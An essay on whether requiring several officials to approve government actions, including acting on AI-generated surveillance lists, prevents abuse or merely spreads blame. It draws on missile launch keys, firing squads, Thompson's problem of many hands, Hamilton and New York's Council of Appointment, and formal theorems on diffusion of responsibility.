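# Joint approval of government AI actions: does it prevent abuse or only spread the blame?

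## Joint approval and the problem of many hands

Joint approval is a rule or practice that requires two or more officials to agree before an action goes ahead. Governments apply such rules to nuclear launches, some surveillance warrants and ordinary payments. Some governments now require them, and some writers propose them, for coercive uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as acting on an AI-generated list of people to watch. Supporters expect a second official to stop improper actions begun by the first. The complaint against sharing decisions is much older than AI. In 1788, Alexander Hamilton, arguing for the proposed United States Constitution, warned that shared executive power hides faults. Scholars of public administration call a similar difficulty the problem of many hands.

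Missile crews and firing squads both divide a single act among several people, for opposite reasons. The two officers in each launch control centre for the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missiles must turn their keys and switches together to send what crews call a launch vote, and a launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* reports that the switches at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site, were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

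A firing squad with a blank round works the other way. The Department of the Army's *Procedure for Military Executions* (1947) required the officer in charge to have eight rifles loaded in his presence, one to three of them with blanks, and to place them in a rack at random. The squad also returned the rifles at random afterwards. The manual doesn't give a reason for these steps. According to Live Science's *Death Penalty By Firing Squad*, when Utah shot a prisoner named Gardner in 2010, one of the five guns held a blank so that nobody could determine who had fired the fatal shot. Gray (2026), in *How does the US Army carry out a firing Squad Execution?*, describes the general purpose of such procedures as limiting individual responsibility for the fatal shot.

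Some firing squads still use blanks. On 5 December 2026 the US Army executed Nidal Hasan, a former army doctor whom a court-martial had convicted of murdering 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) lists four riflemen with live rounds, nine with blanks and an officer in charge. The Army did not explain the proportion or state whether the soldiers knew which rounds they had. South Carolina, by contrast, uses three shooters, all with live ammunition, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Hegseth wants a livestream execution. Here's how firing squads work*.

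### Prevention and attribution

We can judge a shared decision by whether sharing it made abuse or error less likely (prevention) and whether outsiders could establish afterwards who was responsible for what (attribution).

Within limits, the launch keys both guard against abuse and keep responsibility clear. They make it very hard for one officer, or one crew, to launch without orders. If a crew did send an unauthorised vote, investigators would know that both members had taken part, since neither could have sent it alone.

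The blank round does nothing for prevention, because the prisoner dies whichever soldier draws it. It might make matters slightly worse by easing the conscience of someone who would otherwise refuse, though Hasan's squad were all volunteers and so offer no evidence either way. The blank round deliberately prevents attribution, but only of the fatal shot. Nobody may know who fired it, but the Army published the names of those who ordered Hasan's death. President Trump approved the sentence on 2 October 2026, and Acting Secretary of the Army Adam Telle set the time, place and manner four days later. This is why the question of attribution includes the words "and for what".

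If five officials sign every form without reading it, they leave a complete record of who approved each action but prevent no abuse. A secret panel might reject most bad requests and still leave no record of who voted for the one it let through.

Neither military example involves AI, and the missile keys are a poor model for AI approval in that crews do not judge whether a launch is wise. Only the President can authorise a launch, and the Air Force screens out people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as people who might turn them without orders. An official who reviews an AI recommendation, by contrast, is supposed to ask whether it is right. The keys therefore show that a physical rule can stop one person acting alone, but not whether two reviewers would notice a bad output.

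### Unanimity, quorums and chains

Rules for joint approval differ in whether a single refusal can stop an action. Under a unanimity rule, every approver must agree, so any one of them can stop it. The two officers inside a launch centre work under this rule. Under a quorum rule, a set number of approvers is enough. Launch centres work together in roughly this way. Wiese describes how two crews' votes launch, and how other crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The Air Force combines the two rules because it fears both a launch that nobody ordered and a failure to carry out an ordered one.

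In a chain of approval, each office approves one step and passes the case on. Hasan's sentence went from the court-martial through years of appeals, then through the Secretary of the Army and the Secretary of War to the President. If every office can refuse, the chain requires unanimous approval. But often an office checks only its own step or just forwards the papers. It is unclear from the U.S. Army's account whether either secretary could have stopped the sentence.

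Requiring all officials to approve a request blocks more bad requests than requiring a majority, but it also blocks more sound ones. Suppose each of three officials would wrongly approve a bad request with probability p, independently of the others. The request passes with probability p³ if all three must approve it, and 3p²(1 − p) + p³ if two approvals are enough. If p is 20%, a lone official passes 20% of bad requests, a two-of-three quorum 10.4%, and a unanimous panel 0.8%. If each official would approve a sound request 90% of the time, the quorum passes 97.2% of sound requests and the unanimous panel 72.9%.

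This argument depends almost entirely on the officials judging independently. If two of them simply copy the first signature, three approvals filter no better than one. In a chain, the multiplication also works only for flaws that every office looks for, and a flaw that falls outside every office's step passes them all.

The rules also differ in who is pivotal. A person is pivotal if choosing differently would have changed the outcome, given what the others did. When an action goes ahead under a unanimity rule, every approver was pivotal. But when all three members of a two-out-of-three panel approve, none of them was pivotal, and each can truthfully tell an inquiry that refusing would have changed nothing.

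### Thompson's argument

The political theorist Dennis Thompson took up excuses of this sort in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the article that named the problem of many hands. Its opening, reprinted in Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility*, criticises philosophers writing on politics for picturing a solitary leader agonising over a dilemma, which modern government rarely resembles. Many officials contribute to a policy in many different ways, so it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result. A complete record of who drafted, advised and signed would therefore still leave the problem of turning those contributions into blame.

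The problem of many hands can also weaken prevention. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do, and others are less likely to hold them to it. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where several people share responsibility for an outcome and each may feel or appear less answerable for it. Officials who expect that no one will trace a mistake to them have less reason to avoid it. Some may even arrange for their mistakes to be untraceable. The psychologist Albert Bandura, in remarks carried by Stanford News, claimed that people who commit reprehensible acts now deliberately spread responsibility to escape blame, though this general claim about motive would need proof in any particular case.

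Thompson rejects two common solutions to the problem of many hands. The first, hierarchical responsibility, blames whoever ranks highest in the chain of authority. Because superiors control their subordinates imperfectly, this can punish a person for something they could not have prevented. In practice it often punishes nobody, because a leader who announces that he "takes full responsibility" tends to suffer few consequences, and the announcement cuts short the search for anyone else who was responsible.

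The other is collective responsibility, which blames either everyone involved or the institution itself. This makes all members equally guilty or equally excused, even if one official fought a policy and another pushed it. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book, lists the ordinary judgements that Thompson wants to keep: protest lowers a person's responsibility, while greater knowledge, access or resources raise it, as does holding an office with a duty to know or to act. Blaming the institution also still affects individuals, since its members bear many of the consequences of any penalty and have to carry out any reform.

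Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, which rests on two criteria. The causal criterion is met if the outcome would not have happened without the official's act or omission. Dobel notes that Thompson called this test "deliberately weak". Many people can meet it at once, and an official can meet it without being the main cause. The volitional criterion is met if the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and so could have done otherwise. An official must meet the causal criterion to be blamed at all, but the degree of blame depends on how much they knew and how much freedom they had to choose.

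### The excuses officials offer

Each criterion invites its own excuses. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous graduate students' notes on the 1980 article, sorts them into four.

The excuse from alternative cause is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true, because organisations can replace one official with another. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if the excuse clears one official because a colleague would have done the same, it also clears the colleague, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore adopts a test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The test covers a panel that needs two approvals and receives three, because if one approval is set aside, each of the remaining two becomes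 necessary. Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, goes further and denies that responsibility requires causation. If she is right, an official who proves that a signature made no difference may still be responsible for the outcome.

The excuse has more force where the fault was minor, or where the official can add that a replacement would have done worse. Kurt Gerstein, for example, was a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. Claiming that a replacement would have done worse changes the plea from "I was not a cause" to "I was right to stay", which the official then has to defend.

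An official who says "It's not my job" is using the excuse from null cause, which is to deny having contributed at all. The excuse works when the official's position really is far removed from the decision. Advisers are the hard case because someone else made the final choice. For Thompson, their share of the blame depends on how much influence they had.

Ignorance excuses an official only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that officials who did not foresee a particular mistake are still not excused if a competent person in the post should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, an oil executive who rewards crews for finishing quickly is not excused by having failed to foresee that one of them would skip a safety check.

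Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they had a choice but did not set the options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The plea can reduce blame, depending on which alternatives were realistically open and how the constraint came about. Thompson did not much blame Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis, for the steps he had to take in office, but did blame him for accounting practices from earlier years, when Beame had been the city's budget director and controller.

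### Three signatures on a watch list

A hypothetical case illustrates these excuses. A police force uses an AI system to rank residents by predicted risk of violence, and the system produces 200 names for covert surveillance. Under the force's rules, a data chief must certify that the system works, a lawyer must certify that the surveillance is legal, and a commander must authorise it. All three sign. Months later, a journalist finds that the software had merged the records of people who shared an address, and that 40 people on the list were relatives or flatmates of suspects, with no evidence against them.

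The data chief pleads null cause, saying, "I certified software. I didn't decide to watch anyone." But the rules required the data chief's signature before the surveillance could go ahead, so the data chief was an approver, and the surveillance would not have happened without that approval. The excuse would carry some weight if the certificate had been optional advice.

The lawyer offers the excuse of an alternative cause, that another lawyer was on duty and would have signed. That may be true, but under Hart and Honoré's correction the lawyer's signature still counts as a cause. The excuse is stronger only if the lawyer stayed on the case to do some good, such as by striking names off earlier lists.

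The commander pleads ignorance, and whether that is a good excuse depends on the evidence. The commander did not have to foresee the address error. If people in the force commonly knew that such systems produce false matches, and the commander never asked how often, the ignorance was negligent. If the data chief had certified a test that nobody ran, the commander may have a good excuse, and the data chief is in a much worse position.

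So the three signers can still be held responsible if outsiders can find out who knew what. Nobody could apply Thompson's criteria without records of the test, the legal advice and the commander's questions. The number of signatures also isn't evidence of whether joint approval prevents abuse. To judge that, one would need to know how many bad lists the three had refused.

### When the failure belongs to the group

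The case is harder if the data chief ran every test in the manual, the lawyer checked the law carefully, and the commander reasonably relied on both, but no one's duties included checking shared addresses. Forty innocent people still end up under surveillance, and each official can honestly say they did their job properly.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility gaps, which they call voids, from fragmented responsibility. In a void, the combined acts produce a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Chains of approval seem especially prone to fragmentation, since each office answers for its own step and perhaps none answers for the whole.

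Thompson accepts much of this. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, he writes, one can blame every individual as much as each deserves and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of their faults. He also accepts that courts and governments may fine or condemn an organisation, but he objects to blaming only the organisation.

Thompson's reply begins with how people describe the failure. "The environmental harm from the spill" may have no individual author, while "the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well" may well have one. In the police case, "40 people wrongly watched" might become "no one revised the test manual after the force began merging databases", which points to whoever was in charge of the manual. Thompson holds officials responsible for leaving a defect in a procedure if they knew about it and had the power to correct it. In his view, they cannot use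 a structural fault as an excuse, because they are supposed to repair it.

Thompson uses the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what is lost when an inquiry does not trace individual decisions. The commission's members chose not to assign individual blame, and one co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds that this choice weakened the analysis. The report described information that "was not shared" and operations that "were not launched", without naming anyone who had failed to share or launch them, so a reader who wanted to redesign the relevant offices could not tell which ones to start with. That is a good argument for tracing individual decisions even when nobody wants to punish anyone, though it does not show that individual faults explain the whole disaster.

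Thompson admits that many people also write the procedures, some of them long retired, and that those who knew of a flaw may have lacked the power to fix it. In later work he responds by proposing that overseers be named in advance. If nobody knew or should have known about the gap in the police manual, his two criteria leave the 40 people with no individual to blame, but he can offer them a named person who will have to answer if it happens again.

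## Hamilton's warning and New York's Council of Appointment

Thompson wanted governments to name in advance the person who must answer for a failure. Hamilton expected the American presidency to provide such a person. He co-wrote *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed Constitution. In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, he defended the plan for a single President, arguing in part that the public would then know whom to blame.

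### The argument of Federalist 70

Hamilton described two ways of dividing executive power. A state can give the power to two or more people of equal rank, like the two consuls of ancient Rome, or give it in name to one person who needs a council's agreement before acting. He thought few Americans wanted equal co-executives but many wanted a council, which most states already had.

Hamilton had two objections to sharing executive power. The first was that a group decides more slowly and less secretly than one person, and that rivals who share an office obstruct each other. He conceded that this weighed most heavily against equal co-executives and less against a council. The second was that sharing power obscures blame, and he insisted that this applied equally to both. This objection doesn't depend on delay, since a council that settled every case in an afternoon could still hide who was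 at fault.

The objection about blame starts from two ways of holding officials responsible, censure and punishment. Hamilton considered censure more important, especially in an elective office, because officials far more often prove unfit for trust than commit a punishable offence. Sharing power weakens both because it makes it harder to find out who did wrong, and neither the public nor a court can hold anyone responsible until that is known.

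Hamilton gave several reasons why that becomes difficult. The people who share power accuse one another so plausibly that the public can't decide whom to blame. An executive can claim that the council overruled him, or that its members were too divided to agree on anything better, and outsiders can't tell whether this is true. Few citizens will take the trouble to investigate or risk becoming unpopular by doing so. If the members have agreed to protect each other, even a determined investigator may fail. Even when nobody lies, if many people have contributed in different ways and degrees, it may be obvious that they mismanaged something but impossible to say whose fault it was. This last point is close to the problem of many hands, which Thompson described almost two centuries later.

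On Hamilton's account, the public loses two protections when several people share a decision. Public opinion restrains them less, because they divide the censure and because nobody is sure who deserves it. Misconduct also becomes harder to discover, which makes it harder to remove or punish the person responsible. A full published record would end the uncertainty about whom to censure, but five people who openly made a bad decision together would still divide the censure.

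Hamilton also doubted that councils prevent abuse, though their supporters assumed that power is safer in several hands than in one. He argued that a group small enough to serve as an executive council (proposals ranged from six to twelve members) is also small enough for a skilful leader to unite. Once united, its members have more influence than any of them would have alone, while people watch a lone executive more closely and become suspicious sooner.

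### The council Hamilton knew

Hamilton's main American example was his own state. New York's governor shared the veto over bills with one council and the choice of officials with another, the Council of Appointment. McBain (1907), in *DeWitt Clinton and the Origin of the Spoils System in New York*, reprints the article of the 1777 state constitution that created the Council of Appointment. Each year the assembly chose four senators to serve on it, one from each of the state's great districts, and no senator could serve two years in a row. The governor presided and could vote only to break a tie. McBain traces the design to a distrust of governors that dated from colonial times. Choosing members from different districts and replacing them every year was supposed to keep one man from building a political machine through patronage, the power to hand out public jobs.

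In practice a governor needed the support of only two of the four senators. If all four attended and split evenly, he broke the tie. If only three attended, the minimum, two made a majority. Hamilton complained in *The Federalist 77*, published in April 1788, that governors could too often manage two men out of four, and could shut out a stubborn senator by calling meetings at inconvenient times.

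The council met in private, and the constitution was unclear about who could nominate officials. The governor claimed that right, but the public could not see how he used it or when the senators opposed him. When people asked about scandalous appointments, Hamilton wrote, the governor blamed the council and its members blamed his nominations. Public criticism soon faded because no one could tell who was responsible.

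If Hamilton was right, the council both approved unfit people and hid who had chosen them. But he gave no examples, out of "tenderness to individuals", and he had a motive to exaggerate, because Governor George Clinton was leading New York's opposition to the Constitution that Hamilton wanted ratified. McBain calls Hamilton "scarcely a fair critic" and concludes from the council's manuscript minutes and Clinton's papers that Clinton chose officials with some care. McBain notes that Clinton made Robert Yates chief justice in 1790, a year after Yates had run against him for governor. Philip Schuyler did complain in 1785 that many of Clinton's magistrates were "wretches", but Schuyler was Hamilton's father-in-law and had twice lost elections to Clinton.

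Even McBain, whose account is kinder, gives the council little credit. Clinton easily dominated it, so good appointments in those years are mostly evidence of his judgement. The minutes did not normally record nominations, so no one can count the unfit candidates whom the senators turned away. This gap in the record protected the council from blame, but it also makes it impossible to show that the council did much good.

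### The fight over nominations

In 1794 Hamilton's party, the Federalists, exploited the uncertainty about who could nominate. They had won the assembly and wanted Egbert Benson on the state's supreme court. On the first day of the session, they replaced the sitting council before its year was up. One of the new members nominated Benson, and the three Federalists on the council appointed him over Governor Clinton's protest. They then filled other offices with little regard for Clinton's wishes. They removed Thomas Moffat, a county clerk, though nobody had filed a complaint against him, and gave his job to Reuben Hopkins, a council member who abstained from the vote.

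Joint approval did not stop this, but the public learned who was responsible. Clinton refused to sign the minutes, wrote a formal protest and had it published that autumn. Three councillors, including Schuyler, replied in print and admitted that they had removed officers without a hearing or a stated cause. The mutual accusations produced a signed admission rather than the public confusion Hamilton had expected, because the governor and the majority belonged to rival parties and each wanted to expose the other.

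By 1801 the parties had changed places. Governor John Jay was a Federalist, and three of the four councillors were Republicans (Thomas Jefferson's party, not the modern one), led by George Clinton's nephew DeWitt Clinton. At the first meeting, on 11 February, Jay asked that the minutes record his nominations, and the council agreed to record those it acted on. The majority then rejected eight nominations in a row for sheriff of Dutchess County. They said afterwards that all but one of Jay's candidates had been Federalists. So the councillors could refuse a candidate, but they seem to have screened for party more than for fitness.

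On 24 February the majority stopped recording nominations, arguing among other things that earlier councils had never recorded them. When DeWitt Clinton nominated his own candidate at the same meeting, Jay adjourned the council and never recalled it. For months nobody could appoint the mayors of four cities or the sheriffs of eight counties, which supports Hamilton's other argument, about speed.

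Jay unsuccessfully asked the legislature and then the senior judges to decide who could nominate. That October a state convention gave the right equally to the governor and each councillor. Under Jay's reading, a candidate had needed both the governor's nomination and the council's consent, but now three senators could nominate and appoint someone the governor opposed. The assembly picked the council's senators, and once parties had formed, it picked them by party. According to Tufts University's *New York 1804 Council of Appointment*, Republicans took all four seats that year with 78 or 79 votes each, while no Federalist got more than 14. The rules still required several people to agree, but one party had chosen those people because they already agreed.

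### Who was to blame in 1801

George Clinton returned as governor in July 1801, and from August the same council replaced Federalist officials on a large scale. McBain estimates that outright removals did not much exceed a hundred, though many other officials lost their posts when their commissions ran out. DeWitt Clinton defended the policy as a correction, since the Federalists had appointed only their own supporters.

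Outsiders soon knew who was behind the dismissals. One of the first officials dismissed was Daniel Hale, the secretary of state, who was also the council's secretary and had to record his own removal. Within days he described the meeting in the *Albany Gazette*, reporting that the councillor Ambrose Spencer had crossed the room to whisper to DeWitt Clinton just before Clinton proposed Hale's removal. The governor refused to sign many of the minutes, and McBain reports that his disagreement was generally known. Federalist newspapers attacked DeWitt Clinton and Spencer by name.

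Private bargains were harder to trace. The council left only one top state officer in place, the Federalist attorney general, Josiah Ogden Hoffman. In August 1801 Spencer resigned as a district attorney. When a new council met the following February, Hoffman resigned and Spencer replaced him. McBain, writing a century later, thinks the two men had probably made a deal, but he had only circumstantial evidence, and Spencer seems to have denied it. Hamilton had predicted this sort of bargaining for offices in *The Federalist 77*.

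The council clearly failed to prevent abuse. Its members removed officials for belonging to the wrong party, and in 1794 they gave a dismissed clerk's job to one of their own colleagues. It also hid who was to blame, though less consistently than Hamilton claimed. He was right about quiet favours but too sweeping about open quarrels. The public learned most when someone in the room objected and said so in print, as George Clinton did in 1794 and Hale did in 1801.

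It is harder to show that sharing the power caused the abuse. McBain observes that the Federalists also reserved national appointments for their own party under President John Adams, when the President alone nominated and the Senate consented. Parties that wanted jobs for their supporters might have done much the same if the governor had appointed alone.

### Fifteen thousand appointments

By 1821 the council filled 6,663 civil posts, about one for every 200 people in the state, and 8,280 military ones. They ranged from mayors, judges and sheriffs to coroners, notaries and militia officers. In 1820 DeWitt Clinton, by then governor, put the salaries and fees at a million dollars a year. *Reports* (1821), Carter, Stone and Gould's record of the convention that revised the constitution, puts the patronage at about two million.

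Lincoln, in *The Second Constitution, 1821*, reprints an assembly committee's complaint from 1820 that so small a council could not know enough about the people it appointed. The members had to rely on what others told them and could not tell when someone was misleading them. Even five scrupulous members with no party loyalty would have struggled to check thousands of names from counties they hardly knew.

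In this respect the council resembles officials who must approve long lists of names produced by an AI system. They may also lack both the time and the local knowledge to check each name. But the council's history is not evidence of how people treat a machine's recommendations, and councillors who wanted jobs for their allies had a temptation that someone reviewing a surveillance list may not have.

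DeWitt Clinton, who had led the fight against Jay's claim to be the only nominator, later complained about the result. In an 1818 letter that McBain quotes, he told a friend that the governor was in many cases "a mere cypher" in appointments. Hamilton had warned of executives who would claim their council had overruled them. After the 1801 change, a governor could say so truthfully, and the public still had no easy way to tell when it was true. In January 1820 Clinton told the legislature that the council was "almost destitute" of responsibility and asked for a convention. The convention met in 1821 and abolished the council.

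### The case for a council

Some critics of the federal Constitution wanted the President to have a council. George Mason, a Virginia delegate who had refused to sign the Constitution, argued in *Objections to the Constitution of Government Formed by the Convention* (October 1787) that a President without an official council would lack proper information and advice. Favourites would direct him, or he would become a tool of the Senate, or the department heads would form a council themselves. Mason considered this last outcome the most dangerous, because department heads might support oppressive measures to protect themselves from an inquiry into their own misconduct.

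He wanted a council of six instead, with two members each from the eastern, middle and southern states. The House of Representatives would choose them, voting by state, and they would serve the same terms and rotation as senators.

Mason's argument answers Hamilton well by disputing what a council should be compared with. Hamilton compared it with one visible person who decides alone. Mason doubted that such a person would exist, and compared a council with unofficial advisers whom nobody had chosen for the purpose. If he was right, an official council might make it easier to see who had influenced a decision. Mason also noticed that a single officer can hide his own faults. A President with unrestrained power to pardon treason could pardon people he had secretly encouraged to commit it, and so keep his own part from being discovered.

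The disagreement depends partly on whether a council only advises or must consent. Mason wrote mostly of information and advice, and a President who is free to ignore advice cannot claim that his council overruled him. Hamilton accepted an advisory council in Britain, where the law did not hold the king accountable and someone else had to answer for his actions. In a republic, the chief executive was supposed to answer for his own actions, and Hamilton thought even an advisory council would mostly help him avoid blame.

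New York's experience counts against Mason's reliance on regional balance to produce a sound council. The state's 1777 constitution used four districts for the same purpose, and the assembly respected the districts but still filled every seat from one party. The House would have chosen Mason's councillors, just as the assembly chose New York's, so they too could easily have all come from one party once national parties formed.

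### Is the Senate different?

Hamilton supported some kinds of shared approval. In the same series of essays in which he condemned councils, he defended the clause he quotes in *Federalist No. 76*, under which the President nominates judges, ambassadors and other officers, and appoints them with the "advice and consent" of the Senate.

An opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Cato" made nearly the same argument about the Senate that Hamilton made about a council, that it would hide blame. *Cato VI* discusses treaties, which, like appointments, need the Senate's consent. It argues that a President who made a wicked treaty could always plead that the Senate had advised it, and that the Senate, as a collective body, would be hard to hold to account. Cato wanted to require the House of Representatives to agree as well, which might stop more bad treaties but would divide the blame for the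 rest even further.

In *The Federalist 77* Hamilton relied on two differences between Senate confirmation and New York's council. Only the President could nominate, so the public would blame him alone for a bad nomination and the Senate alone for rejecting a good one. If a bad appointment went through, both would share the disgrace, "though in different degrees". Nominations would also become widely known because they went before an entire branch of the legislature, whereas a few men meeting in private could keep their dealings secret. He added that the Senate's larger size would make it harder for the executive to influence.

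These are good reasons to prefer the Senate to the council New York had, but they don't show that every council must fail. A small council could also have a single nominator and publish its minutes, and for 13 days in February 1801 New York's came fairly close. The entry for one rejected candidate records that Jay nominated him and that every councillor except Mr Sanders refused consent, which is enough for a reader to assign responsibility. Hamilton therefore went too far when he wrote that every council of appointment, "however constituted", would be a conclave. Still, the majority dropped the practice at the first meeting where the quarrel became serious. A council that controls its own minutes can always do that, so the duty to keep a record would have to be imposed from outside the council.

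The Senate only partly met Hamilton's conditions. He predicted publicity, but the appointments clause settles who nominates without requiring the Senate to debate nominations in public. Fixed roles also address only uncertainty about who did what. The President and the Senate still share the blame for a bad appointment, as Hamilton admitted, and each senator bears only a fraction of the Senate's part. A President can therefore still use a weaker form of Cato's excuse by saying that the Senate approved a bad choice, though not that the Senate made it.

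Hamilton also wrongly assumed that the President would need the Senate's consent to dismiss officers as well as to appoint them. In 1789 Congress agreed that the President could dismiss them without that consent, so a President who dismissed his opponents could not blame a council for it.

New York moved closer to Hamilton's position after 1821. Under the new constitution, the governor made most appointments with the consent of the state senate, and voters elected more officials directly, according to a county history on croton.news.

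## A proof that avoiding shared blame requires a single decider

Hamilton wanted one person to nominate officials so that the public would know whom to blame for a bad choice. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved a theorem with a similar conclusion about officials who decide one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. The only way to ensure that no two of them ever share responsibility for the result is to leave the final decision entirely to one person. The theorem uses a narrower definition of responsibility than Thompson's, and what it implies for joint approval depends heavily on that definition.

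### Decisions as trees

Naumov and Tao model each decision procedure as a tree. An official at the root picks one of several branches, and each branch leads either to another official, who picks next, or to a final outcome. The tree is finite and nothing happens by chance, so the officials' choices determine the outcome.

The paper's main example is how a bill becomes law in the United States. It treats Congress as a single decider. Congress can kill the bill at once or send it to the President, who signs or vetoes it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die.

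Naumov and Tao start from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed, and doubted, in 1969. Under their definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A strategy is a plan covering all of that person's remaining turns.

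Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have prevented the bill's defeat by signing it, and Congress could have prevented it by overriding the veto, so both are responsible. Naumov and Tao say a procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more people are responsible for at least one possible outcome. Unlike the psychologists' sense of the phrase, this definition depends only on how many people are responsible.

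A dictator at a given point is someone who can guarantee any outcome still possible, whatever the others do. In this simplified version, Congress is a dictator from the start, because it can kill a bill by rejecting it or make it law by passing it and overriding any veto. The President is never a dictator. In an elected dictatorship, every route through the tree reaches a point where somebody is a dictator. This doesn't require an actual election, because the earlier moves determine who will decide.

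### The two results

The main theorem is that any procedure that never allows diffusion of responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. The conclusion is stronger with only two officials, because one of them must be a dictator from the start. So if an agency requires two signatures, no extra round, override or change of order can guarantee that the signers never share responsibility, unless it gives one of them control of the whole decision.

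Having a dictator is necessary for avoiding shared responsibility, but not sufficient. In the lawmaking example, Congress is a dictator, yet Congress and the President can both be responsible for a bill's defeat. (Naumov and Tao write in their introduction that this procedure is not an elected dictatorship, but under their formal definition it is.) Removing the President from the procedure would be sufficient. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, there was no national executive to veto laws, so only Congress was ever responsible.

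Three officials can avoid sharing blame even if none of them has control from the start. In a procedure that Naumov and Tao invented, a colonial assembly sends each bill either to the king, who decides, or to the governor. The governor either returns the bill to the assembly for a final vote or passes it to the king for a final decision. Only whoever makes the final decision is responsible. A police equivalent would be letting a lawyer choose whether the commander or a judge rules on a surveillance request. This satisfies the theorem, but it is no longer joint approval, because only the final decider has to agree.

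### Why the result holds

Colonial Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut had a simpler procedure, in which the assembly passed a bill and the English king could veto it. Because either could have stopped a bill, they shared responsibility for every law. Avoiding this would have required taking that power from one of them. If the assembly had to forward every bill, the king alone would decide, and if the king lost his veto, the assembly alone would.

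In the general argument, the last person with a real choice between outcomes is responsible for whatever happens, because they could have chosen differently. Suppose someone earlier could have ended the matter by refusing but let it continue, and the last person approved. Both could have stopped the action, so they share responsibility. To avoid shared responsibility, no earlier move may settle the matter or even exclude one of the outcomes. The last person to decide can then choose any outcome, which makes them a dictator at that point.

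This sketch ignores trees with redundant steps, such as one official choosing twice in a row. Naumov and Tao use a technique called bisimulation to replace any such tree with the smallest one that gives everybody the same powers. They show that the replacement does not change who is responsible or whether the procedure is an elected dictatorship, and then carry out the proof on the smaller tree.

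For two officials, the proof also uses the fact that one player can always force a win in a finite two-player game where each player sees every move and exactly one must win. The procedure can be treated as such a game, won by the first official to reach a point where they are a dictator. The official who can force a win can therefore secure control of the decision from the start, and so is already a dictator.

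### Three officials, two rules

Suppose officials A, B and C vote in that order on a harmful action, and each hears the earlier votes. If the action needs all three approvals and gets them, each official could have stopped it by refusing, so all three are responsible.

If two of three approvals are enough, responsibility depends on who voted which way and when. Suppose A and B both approve. A could not have stopped the action alone, because B and C might both have approved after A's refusal. B could not have stopped it either, because C might have approved after B's refusal. C's vote came too late to matter. So nobody counts as responsible, although two officials knowingly and freely approved the action.

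If A refuses and the other two approve, B and C are both responsible, since either could have blocked the action with a second refusal. If A approves, B refuses and C approves, only C is responsible. A was just as pivotal as C given how the others voted, but is not responsible under this definition because A could not have guaranteed any outcome at the time.

The official who votes first under this rule can therefore never be responsible for letting the action through. An official who wants the action but not the responsibility thus has a reason to vote early.

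A secret vote changes the results again. If the officials mark their ballots without seeing each other's, and two approvals are enough, no single official can guarantee a refusal. Nobody is therefore responsible for an approval, even if the ballots later become public. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. This is possible because the theorem covers only officials who act in turn. But the vote avoids shared responsibility by leaving nobody responsible, so it does little to help establish who was at fault. Under a unanimity rule, secrecy makes no difference, since each official still has a veto.

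### When nobody is responsible

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, treat diffusion (more than one person being responsible for a harm) and responsibility gaps (nobody being responsible) as separate faults. Changing the order of decisions can replace one fault with the other. In their example, a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must field a woman and a man in matching colours. If they choose costumes independently and all three clash, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible.

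Changing who decides first doesn't always help. In many US states, a governor can grant clemency to a condemned prisoner only if a board also supports it. Jiang and Naumov imagine that the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves the prisoner innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused it. The governor never got to decide. Under their definition, nobody is responsible for the death, and letting the governor go first only swaps the two roles.

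Clemency, like the three officials' decision, requires unanimous approval, but here the harm comes from refusing. The unanimity rule makes everybody responsible for a harmful action but can leave nobody responsible for a harmful refusal. A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), describes the same problem with nuclear missiles. If the President orders a launch and both officers turn their keys, all three are responsible. If the President fails to order retaliation after an attack, nobody is responsible, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would obey. Likewise, if three officials must approve surveillance and the first rejects a well-founded request, none of them is responsible for the attack that the surveillance would have prevented.

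A second theorem in the companion paper covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, including those in which people act simultaneously. For these decisions, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem fails if there is a third option, such as "maybe", because one person may then be able to prevent any particular outcome without being able to guarantee one.

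In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a university dean can either settle a question personally or send it to three colleagues, who vote by secret ballot. None of the colleagues is ever responsible, because none can guarantee a result. The dean is always responsible, because the dean could have decided the question either way before handing it over. By the same reasoning, a minister who could have ruled on an AI surveillance request but sent it to a panel would remain responsible for the panel's decision.

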